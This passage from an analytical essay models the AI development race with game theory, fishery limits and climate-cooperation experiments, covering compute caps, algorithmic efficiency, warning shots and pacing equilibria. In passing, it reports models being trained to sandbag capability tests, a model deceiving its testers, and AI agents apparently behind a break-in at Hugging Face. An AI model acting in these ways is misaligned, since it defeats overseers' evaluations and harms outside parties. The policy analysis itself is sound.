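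The Carnegie paper argues that democracies should build more computing capacity, because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so to cause a catastrophic accident if they lead the race. This is a strong argument against democracies capping only their own computing power, but a weaker one against a cap that binds both sides.

### Why chips are easier to count than fish

AI chips should be easier to count than Newfoundland's cod, whose numbers the fishery's managers badly misjudged. Chips don't reproduce, and only a few companies can design or make the advanced ones. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports its estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and sales records would help to find the rest. But being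 able to count chips doesn't give a government the power to limit their use. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, and that an alarmed president couldn't simply reorganise them.

Developers might also try to avoid the large sites by spreading a training run across many small ones. According to another of Alexander's posts, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it still used specialised AI chips. Training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, by the scenario's estimate. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, even in different buildings. That would make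 a dispersed project illegal, though inspectors would still have to find it.

A bigger gap in a cap on training is that developers can also improve results by running a finished model for longer on each problem. The same chips can do both jobs, and the two are hard to separate because much modern training consists of running a model on problems and adjusting it according to how well it does. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses part of this. Rodriguez and Cox list another option, requiring companies to use, for example, 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. But a company whose total compute quadrupled could then use four times as much compute for research. The rule would have to lower the research share to 5 per cent to keep that company's research compute constant.

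### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

The main weakness of a fixed cap on compute is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with less. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start (3 × 3 × 3). If it falls to a sixth each year, the figure is 216 times.

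Published estimates of this rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' test results to estimate how much compute they need to reach a given level of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines how efficiently language models learn to predict text. It puts the total gain over about a decade at 3,360-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. An earlier estimate was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year.

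| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain under a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3-fold, on average | 11-fold |
| Scher and colleagues, citing earlier work | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 8- to 216-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 216-fold |
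| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 729-fold (range 27 to 64,000) |

Fisheries have the same problem when they limit the days boats may spend at sea. Crews buy stronger engines and better sonar, so they catch more in the same number of days. In *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (2019), Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly found that most estimates of this improvement were between 2 and 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a fleet's fishing power doubles in about 23 years. If AI developers get three times as much from the same computing power each year, what they can do under a fixed cap doubles in less than eight months.

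A cap might slow this progress as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many of the gains depended on scale. In very small training runs, the new methods it tested were only about eight times as efficient as the old ones. Developers limited to smaller runs might therefore gain less from the methods they already have and find it harder to discover new ones. But a cap would also give them a stronger reason to look for new methods, as the chip shortage has in China, and AI systems that could do research themselves might help find them faster.

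Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Another such jump could make a cap that had worked for several years much too loose.

Efficiency gains make permits less suited to compute than to carbon. A more efficient factory can make the same goods with less pollution, which is what the regulator wants, but a more efficient AI developer can build a more capable model with the same permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes using permits to encourage efficiency in order to promote sustainability and wider access. Encouraging efficiency makes sense for those purposes, but it would undermine a cap meant to limit capability.

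### Lowering the cap or limiting capability

One response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to compensate, and the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below one chip after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them all or should try.

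They would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and they suggest checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would seriously restrict scientific freedom, which they regret but consider necessary.

*AI 2040* would slow some research on algorithms but require companies to publish what they find. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A co-author replied that restricting what researchers could say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant, who had helped produce the scenario, preferred to restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thought this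 might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate seems optimistic unless a shortage of compute also considerably slows the discovery of better algorithms.

Another option is to limit capability directly. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, but they don't loosen a ceiling on capability itself. The ceiling is like a limit on a fishing fleet's catch, whereas a compute cap is like a limit on its days at sea. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China raise a capability ceiling together, at the same rate.

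Developers can't be sure how capable a model is until they have trained it. By then it may be dangerous, and someone could steal it or use it in secret. A company might also train its models to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting both capability and compute. The government would measure capability, partly with private tests that are harder to game, and use the results to adjust how much compute companies must keep out of research. Companies might also have to wait, perhaps nine months, before using a new model to help develop its successors.

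Regulators would then set limits much as fisheries managers adjust a catch limit to each year's survey. Fisheries scientists can estimate how small a stock can get before it is in danger of collapse, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how capable a model can be before it is likely to cause a disaster.

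## Harm that comes late or at an unknown point

A fishing village that sees its catches shrinking has a reason to fish less before the fish are gone. AI developers may have a similar reason to hold back if they can see a disaster coming. How strong that reason is depends on how far off the harm is, whether anyone knows what would trigger it, and who can see the signs.

### How delay shrinks a loss

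Discounting makes a distant loss count for less, just as it weakens a threat of future punishment. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in ten years' time counts as 100/1.03¹⁰ today, or about 74. At 10 per cent a year, it counts as about 39. Governments often use rates near 3 per cent to assess public projects, while companies often want their investments to return 10 per cent or more.

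Delay can therefore change the game developers are playing. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two developers faced a stag hunt if each would lose more than 90 in a disaster, and a prisoner's dilemma if each would lose between 45 and 90. Suppose each would lose 200, but only ten years after the winner collects the prize. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, that loss is equivalent to 149 today, so they still face a stag hunt. Discounted at 10 per cent, it is equivalent to 77, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

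Discounting matters less if a disaster would follow soon after someone built the dangerous system. Even at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the loss of 200 has to be more than eight years away before the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Discounting is a bigger obstacle to preventing slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over the economy.

The risk of catastrophe can make people less patient, according to work by Growiec and Prettner that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* discusses. Suppose someone discounts future benefits at 3 per cent a year and also sees a 5 per cent chance each year that a catastrophe will end everything. A benefit of 100 in ten years is then worth about 45 to them instead of 74, so they have less reason to pay for safety work that takes a decade to produce results.

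Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested the effect of delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, each player had €40 and decided over ten rounds how much to give to a climate advertising campaign. If a group gave more than half its money, every member earned a €45 bonus. Most groups reached the target when players would get the bonus the next day, fewer did when they would have to wait seven weeks, and none did when the money would instead pay for planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations.

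Ordinary discounting can't explain why seven weeks made a difference, because at 10 per cent a year the wait takes only 57 cents off the value of €45. The players may have been much more impatient than that, or doubted that they would ever get the money. With only about ten groups in each version, the difference could also be chance. The oak-tree version changed who benefited as well as when, so its result may reflect generosity more than patience.

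In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied generosity towards later generations in a game. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. The present group gains nothing from restraint, and later groups cannot repay it.

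When each member decided alone, groups almost always destroyed the pool, although most members took a sustainable amount. If three people take 10 each and two take 20, the total is 70, which destroys the pool. The pool usually survived when members voted and everyone received the median vote. Here the median is 10, so the group takes 50. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. But it worked only when the result bound everyone. If the vote binds just the three moderate members, the other two still take 20 each and destroy the pool. Similarly, a majority of AI developers could vote to slow down but be unable to stop the rest.

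### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Hauser's players were protecting strangers. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues studied groups whose own money was at risk. Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 in total. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not given. If it failed, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money too, depending on the version of the game.

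A player who gives a fair share of the target, €20, keeps €20. If nobody gives anything and the chance of loss is *p*, each player can expect to keep €40(1 − *p*). Giving the fair share is therefore better only if 20 > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be more than one half.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each can expect if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
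|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People did respond to the size of the risk. But even when the risk was 90 per cent, and members of a successful group ended up five times as well off as members of a group that gave nothing, half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Giving makes sense only if the others also give enough, and players could not talk to each other. Each could also hope that somebody else would make up the shortfall.

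*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes two changes that helped in later versions of this game: adding a target halfway through, which modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one, and letting players announce what they intended to give. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues tested announcements after a computer had made three players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Without announcements, the players who had kept their money went on giving much less than the rest. Groups succeeded much more often when announcements let these players promise to make up for it.

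Unequal starting positions would probably be a problem for AI developers too, because some would already be ahead when any agreement began. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players starting sums between €20 and €60 and found that the inequality led to an unfair division of the effort.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players knew exactly what they had to achieve. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. Players were in groups of ten, and each could buy the group up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips,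 but neither was binding.

An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine players buy 135 between them, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. A player who trusts the others to buy their shares therefore has good reason to buy his own. The fear of crossing the threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, much like a stag hunt.

Now suppose the players know only that the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Each chip after the hundredth reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Together with the usual €0.05, this makes the chip worth €0.20 to a buyer who pays €1 for it. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would do best to buy all 200. But no individual gains by buying an expensive chip, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

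Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with 400 students. In some, the loss was uncertain too, at anything between €10 and €20.

| What players knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
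| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing where the disaster would begin ruined cooperation, but not knowing how bad it would be did no harm. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others, then bought about half as much. Of the players who knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player broke a pledge.

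In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg later tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. They predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it. We can estimate that level for this game. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, a chip within that range is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 to its buyer. That exceeds its price of €1 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Hurlstone and colleagues report the results of the 2014 experiment.

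| Where the threshold could be | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if the group is one chip short | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The students can't all have done this calculation, but they behaved much as it predicts.

Players in these experiments chose only once, but governments and companies can learn more and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, each starting with 40 Australian dollars. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

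| What groups knew | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no measurable benefit. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half. Groups that received it also avoided the loss more often, but with ten groups in each version, that difference was not statistically significant. Even with the more precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. They would have been completely safe if each member had given $2 more than the fair share of $20, but only a fifth of the groups gave that much.

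Groups facing an uncertain threshold did far better in this game than in the single-choice game, where almost none had any chance of avoiding the loss. Repeated play may well have helped, though Hurlstone and colleagues caution that the two games differ in several ways. They also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

AI seems to have an unknown threshold, since nobody can place the danger point to within 10 per cent. There may not be a single threshold, since the danger could rise gradually. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) found that how the risk rises strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. If risk jumps at a known point, everyone has a reason to stop just short of it, but if it rises gradually, there is no obvious place to stop and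 each further step adds only a little to the danger.

Developers could set a limit of their own, such as a ceiling on computing power, and everyone would know what it was. But exceeding it would not automatically cause a disaster, the way falling below 150 chips did for the students, so the other developers or a government would have to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg reached a similar conclusion about climate treaties and recommended measures such as trade restrictions, which the Montreal Protocol used to protect the ozone layer.

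### Who can see the warning signs

A warning is most useful if everyone can understand it. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Satellites confirmed it, and maps of the ozone hole showed people with no training how large it was. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, researchers were still arguing about the cause, but the hole was hard to deny.

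Estimates of a fish stock are easier to dispute, especially when they change as sharply as the mackerel advice did. A government that dislikes this year's estimate can hope for a better one next year.

Warnings about AI, like estimates of fish stocks, are open to dispute. When a model deceives its testers in an experiment, experts can disagree about whether this is a sign of serious danger or a response to an artificial situation. Much of the evidence is also held by the companies competing to build AI, a problem that fisheries have to a lesser degree. A developer can see a model behave badly months before outsiders know that the model exists.

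Some failures become public anyway because they hurt someone other than the developer. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in in July 2026 before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The case also shows that a company may not notice everything its systems do. Outsiders are less likely to hear about failures that stay inside the developer's network, even though these might give an earlier warning.

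### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

A warning shot is a visible harm, short of catastrophe, that shows what a larger harm could look like. For example, an AI system might set off a financial crash while trying to maximise its returns, or cut off power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Both examples come from *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan argues that as long as the winner of the race takes everything, a warning shot would not persuade rivals to cooperate, though some people expect it would.

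His argument relies on the cancellation described earlier, in which a loss that everyone shares drops out of the decision to race. Suppose that advanced AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 10, and it has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. If each side would lose 50 in a disaster, deploying first is worth 60 − 20 − 10, or 30, while letting the rival deploy is worth −20. Suppose that, after a warning shot, both sides believe they would each lose 500 instead. Deploying first is then worth −150, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. The advantage of going first is 50 in both cases, so a developer would go ahead even though it expected to lose heavily. Tan calls this the suicide region.

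A warning shot could even speed up the race if developers trust their own work more than their rivals'. A developer that thinks its system is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 per cent will believe that going first also lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That adds 5 to the advantage of going first if a disaster would mean a loss of 50, and 50 if the loss would be 500, so the developer that most fears a disaster has the strongest reason to hurry.

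Tan allows one exception, which is that a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. They might make a developer post a large deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, or make the winner share the prize. In the example with equally safe systems, going first has no advantage once the loser is guaranteed about 42 per cent of the prize.

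Tan assumes that a warning shot changes only what people believe about the size of a disaster, but it would probably also change how likely they think one is. Unlike size, likelihood affects the advantage of going first, because an unsafe system earns its owner nothing. If the chance of safe deployment in the example fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the advantage would fall from 50 to 20. This weakens Tan's conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because the chance would have to fall to 10 per cent for the advantage to disappear.

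A more serious problem is that Tan assumes waiting doesn't change the risk. In his model, the chance of safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research. But when he compares going first with going second, he assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Suppose the rival needs another year, during which safety research raises the chance of safe deployment from 60 to 70 per cent. Letting the rival go first then reduces the chance of disaster from 40 to 30 per cent. The advantage of going first is 50 minus a tenth of the loss, so a developer that thinks it would lose more than 500 in a disaster does better to wait. In that case, a warning shot could persuade it to hold back.

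*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* responds to a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. It argues that their model describes developers who have not started racing, whereas its own assumes the rival accelerates. This distinction seems a fair way to reconcile the two results, but it also limits Tan's claim. He may be right about the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, when a rival will soon deploy regardless of what others do. Earlier, a rival can still respond to restraint, and a year's delay can still make the technology safer.

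*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what safety work can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A higher hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet) makes it easier to sustain pacing, which means holding capability to the speed of safety work. The hazard rate matters because a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up and so protects its own future profits. However, both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is. If they had only a rough idea, they would lose the clear stopping point that made cooperation possible in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

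Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, also found that developers become cautious when the danger is high enough. In their model, developers copy whoever is doing well. Suppose they compete for a large prize, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Safe development is better for everyone once unsafe development carries more than a 33 per cent risk of disaster, but it spreads by itself only when that risk is above 78 per cent. A warning shot that raised the perceived risk from 20 to 50 per cent would therefore leave developers racing even though they would all be better off if they stopped, while one that raised it from 50 to 80 per cent would end the race. But a disaster in this model wipes out only the unsafe developer's gains, so the model can't be used to answer Tan's point about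 losses that everyone shares.

Experiments give mixed evidence about how people would react. In the game run by Milinski and colleagues, no groups succeeded when the chance of loss was 10 per cent and half did when it was 90 per cent, but players could not win a race by refusing to cooperate. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, they could, and they were just as reckless at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60. Players in both experiments had only read about the danger, and people who had just lived through a real accident might take it more seriously.

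## When rival firms would slow down of their own accord

A warning can slow a race only if the developers who take it seriously would benefit from slowing down. That depends on how much profit they would give up and what their rivals would do next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh worked out how dangerous development has to be before two firms that care only about profit slow down without a government forcing them to.

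### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), while the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. Both firms are safe while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both risk losing all their future profits, and the risk may grow with its distance above the threshold. If it then pauses, the danger lasts until safety work raises the threshold to the level of its model. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger.

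When a firm develops at full speed, its own profit grows at rate *α* and its rival's shrinks at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if both race.

Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, the discount rate is 3, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate). If two firms start level at the threshold and both pace, they move at speed 0.5, so their profits grow at 0.5 and they face no hazard. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at 1, so racing is worth 1/(3 + hazard − 1), or 1/(2 + hazard).

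The unit of time is arbitrary. If the firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years, and 0.4 means 12 years of current profit. The table uses this conversion to show what a firm gets if each firm chooses its speed once and for all.

| | Hazard 0.3 (1% a year) | Hazard 0.7 (2.3% a year) | Hazard 1.2 (4% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Both race | 13.0 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
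| It races, rival paces | 16.7 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| It paces, rival races | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm would rather both race than both slow down, even though there is a 26 per cent chance of disaster within 30 years if both race. The public might see this outcome as a tragedy, though the firms don't. At a hazard of 0.7 the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.2 they face a stag hunt.

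The game changes at hazards of 0.5 and 1.0. In general, these cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth, but regains (1 − *g*)*β* if its rival slows down too. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm loses when both slow down, and the upper cutoff is what a firm loses when it slows down alone.

Firms that can watch and respond to each other do better than firms that choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh found two cutoffs for a constant hazard. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be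 worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

### Why slowing down alone may not be enough

The firms can escape the prisoner's dilemma at a hazard of 0.7 because they see each other's progress and can respond at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and firms that are level at the threshold move at the threshold's speed. If one of them breaks away, the other is behind, so it races too. The defector hoped for 13.6 but gets 11.1, less than the 12.0 it could have had by pacing. The follower races because doing so raises its profit and, as long as it is behind, adds no danger.

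But one firm can't reach the better outcome just by slowing down. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold with a small lead that earns it 16 per cent more than the other. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up in three years. How much the leader gains or loses by slowing depends on what the follower does next.

| What happens | Value to the leader (years of its current profit) |
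|---|---|
| The leader races immediately and the follower races too | 11.1 |
| The leader slows down, and both pace once they are level | 11.5 |
| The leader slows down, the follower never does, and the leader races again once they are level | 10.8 |

A leader will let the follower catch up if it expects the follower to then slow down. The follower has no reason to slow down while it is behind, but it does once going further would put it above the threshold. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, one firm's credible promise to go slower is enough to slow its rivals.

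A leader that expects the follower to race past it will race immediately, and that expectation helps keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh give a similar example with a hazard that rises with distance, in which slowing down alone is worth 0.3396 and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is small, so a modest change in what firms expect of each other could decide whether they slow down or race.

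Whether a leader waits also depends on the size of its lead. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its earnings exceed the rival's by no more than about 34 per cent. With a bigger lead, it has too much to lose, so it races even if it is sure that the follower would pace later. If the hazard rises with distance, a leader already above the threshold may race a little further before it stops to wait.

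At a hazard of 1.2, a leader with a 16 per cent profit advantage gets 9.5 by slowing down until the follower catches up and then racing again, and 9.4 by racing throughout. It gains even if the follower never slows down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is level with its rival may also be able to pause first, because the rival then becomes the leader and has its own reason to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. Their proof requires safety work to advance at more than half of full speed and the discount rate to exceed *α*.

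### When the threat of racing sustains pacing

In the pacing strategy, each firm responds only to the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms could also sustain pacing with a grim trigger if two conditions hold.

The threat of permanent racing can keep firms pacing if two conditions hold. First, the threat must be believable. Racing forever has to be a best response to a rival that does the same, so the hazard must never exceed the upper cutoff, above which a leading firm would rather slow down than carry out its threat. Second, each firm must prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing at every level of capability they will reach. The firms do not also need to be patient enough to forgo a quick gain, because a rival that responds at once leaves no time to make one. Patience would matter if firms took time to detect that a rival had sped up.

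In the worked example, no threat can sustain permanent pacing at a hazard of 0.3, because a firm that races gets at least 13.0 whatever its rival does. The two conditions hold at hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, where the pacing strategy already works without a trigger. Above 1.0, the threat isn't believable, but pacing doesn't depend on it. The trigger is more useful when profits don't follow the simple formula, because the result also covers firms whose profits respond differently to progress.

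### Faster safety work, patience and an early start

If safety work advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5, firms that pace give up less growth, and the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium alongside racing at a hazard of 0.3, and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium at 0.7. Safety research therefore makes a given level of capability safer and also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing.

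Faster safety work can also make racing more attractive. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety work makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold. But it also reduces the growth that firms give up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect is larger, provided that each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the one before. Even if safety work advances almost as fast as racing firms can, however, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises gently enough.

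A firm's patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, the greatest danger comes late in the race, so patient firms give it more weight and are more willing to slow down.

Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. Two level firms above the threshold can pause and wait for safety work to catch up, but they remain in danger while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, they will wait only if catching up takes no more than about two years. If it would take longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to about five and a half years. By this reckoning, a voluntary slowdown gets harder to achieve the longer firms put it off.

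### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had earlier studied a race in which two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The model has no safety research. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of technology, and it ends when both firms have stopped. The firms then keep the profits from what they have built.

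A small further step raises a firm's profit by some proportion but risks losing all of it. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore continues until the proportional gain from the next step no longer exceeds the risk of losing everything. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, this rule sets two limits on how far the more advanced firm goes. The lower limit is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never left the starting point, would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and thought the rival was about to stop.

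Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a "score contest" in which a firm at technology level *x*, whose rival is at level *y*, gets a share *eˣ*/(*eˣ* + *eʸ*) of a prize. Firms at the same level get half each, and a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 per cent. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of the firm's own technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so at level *x* it is 0.2*e*^(0.4*x*).

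When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard reaches 0.8 when *x* is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, which is the upper limit. For the monopolist, the rate is 0.3 + 1/(*eˣ* + 1). The second term, the gain from a larger share, is below 0.5 because a firm that already has most of the prize has little more to take. The monopolist's rate equals the hazard when *x* is about 1.9, which is the lower limit.

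If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, neither could gain share from the other, so only the growth of the prize would matter to them. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at a level of about 1.0. The chance of disaster along the way differs greatly across the three cases.

| Stopping point | Level of technology | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stop under a binding agreement | 1.0 | 22% |
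| Monopolist (lower limit) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Level firm that thinks its rival is about to stop (upper limit) | 3.5 | 78% |

Without a binding agreement, the firms can't stop together early. Suppose both plan to stop at 2. If one does, the other can take a larger share by going on alone to about 2.8, so neither wants to keep to the plan. A firm that stops at 3.5 knows that its rival will see it stop and will have nothing to gain by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different points below it. They also calculated an equilibrium in which one firm always stops first if the two would stop at different points. With rivalry as moderate as in this example, both firms go to the upper limit.

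Having information about each other limits how far rival firms will race, but the limit can be much too high. Even with perfect information, two rational firms may run a 78 per cent risk of disaster when a binding agreement would have kept it to 22 per cent.

A technology that looks more dangerous from the start can turn out safer, because the firms stop much sooner. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the upper limit falls to about 1.7 and the chance of disaster on the way there falls from 78 to 63 per cent.

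Fudenberg and Koh's August revision of *Racing to Ruin* defends the model's assumption that stopping is permanent by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be too costly. That might be true of a company that left the business, but one that paused for six months would probably keep its chips and most of its staff. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model's upper limit no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat of resuming could prolong a race or hold both firms to an early stop.

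The other assumption is that finished systems are harmless. If they remain dangerous after development stops, stopping spares a firm only the increase in the hazard that another step would bring. The firm then has to compare the gain from that step with this increase divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the score contest with a discount rate of 0.1, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while level firms always gain 0.8 from another step. The upper limit disappears, and the firms may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh say such firms have nothing left to lose, because a high, inescapable risk makes their future less worth protecting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, finished systems also remain dangerous, but safety work can catch up with them, which gives firms a reason to wait.

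### More firms and unequal firms

Both papers are still changing, so their exact results may shift. Fudenberg's list in *Working Papers* dates *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to October 2026 and *Racing to Ruin* to November. The bigger question is how much the results depend on having two similar firms.

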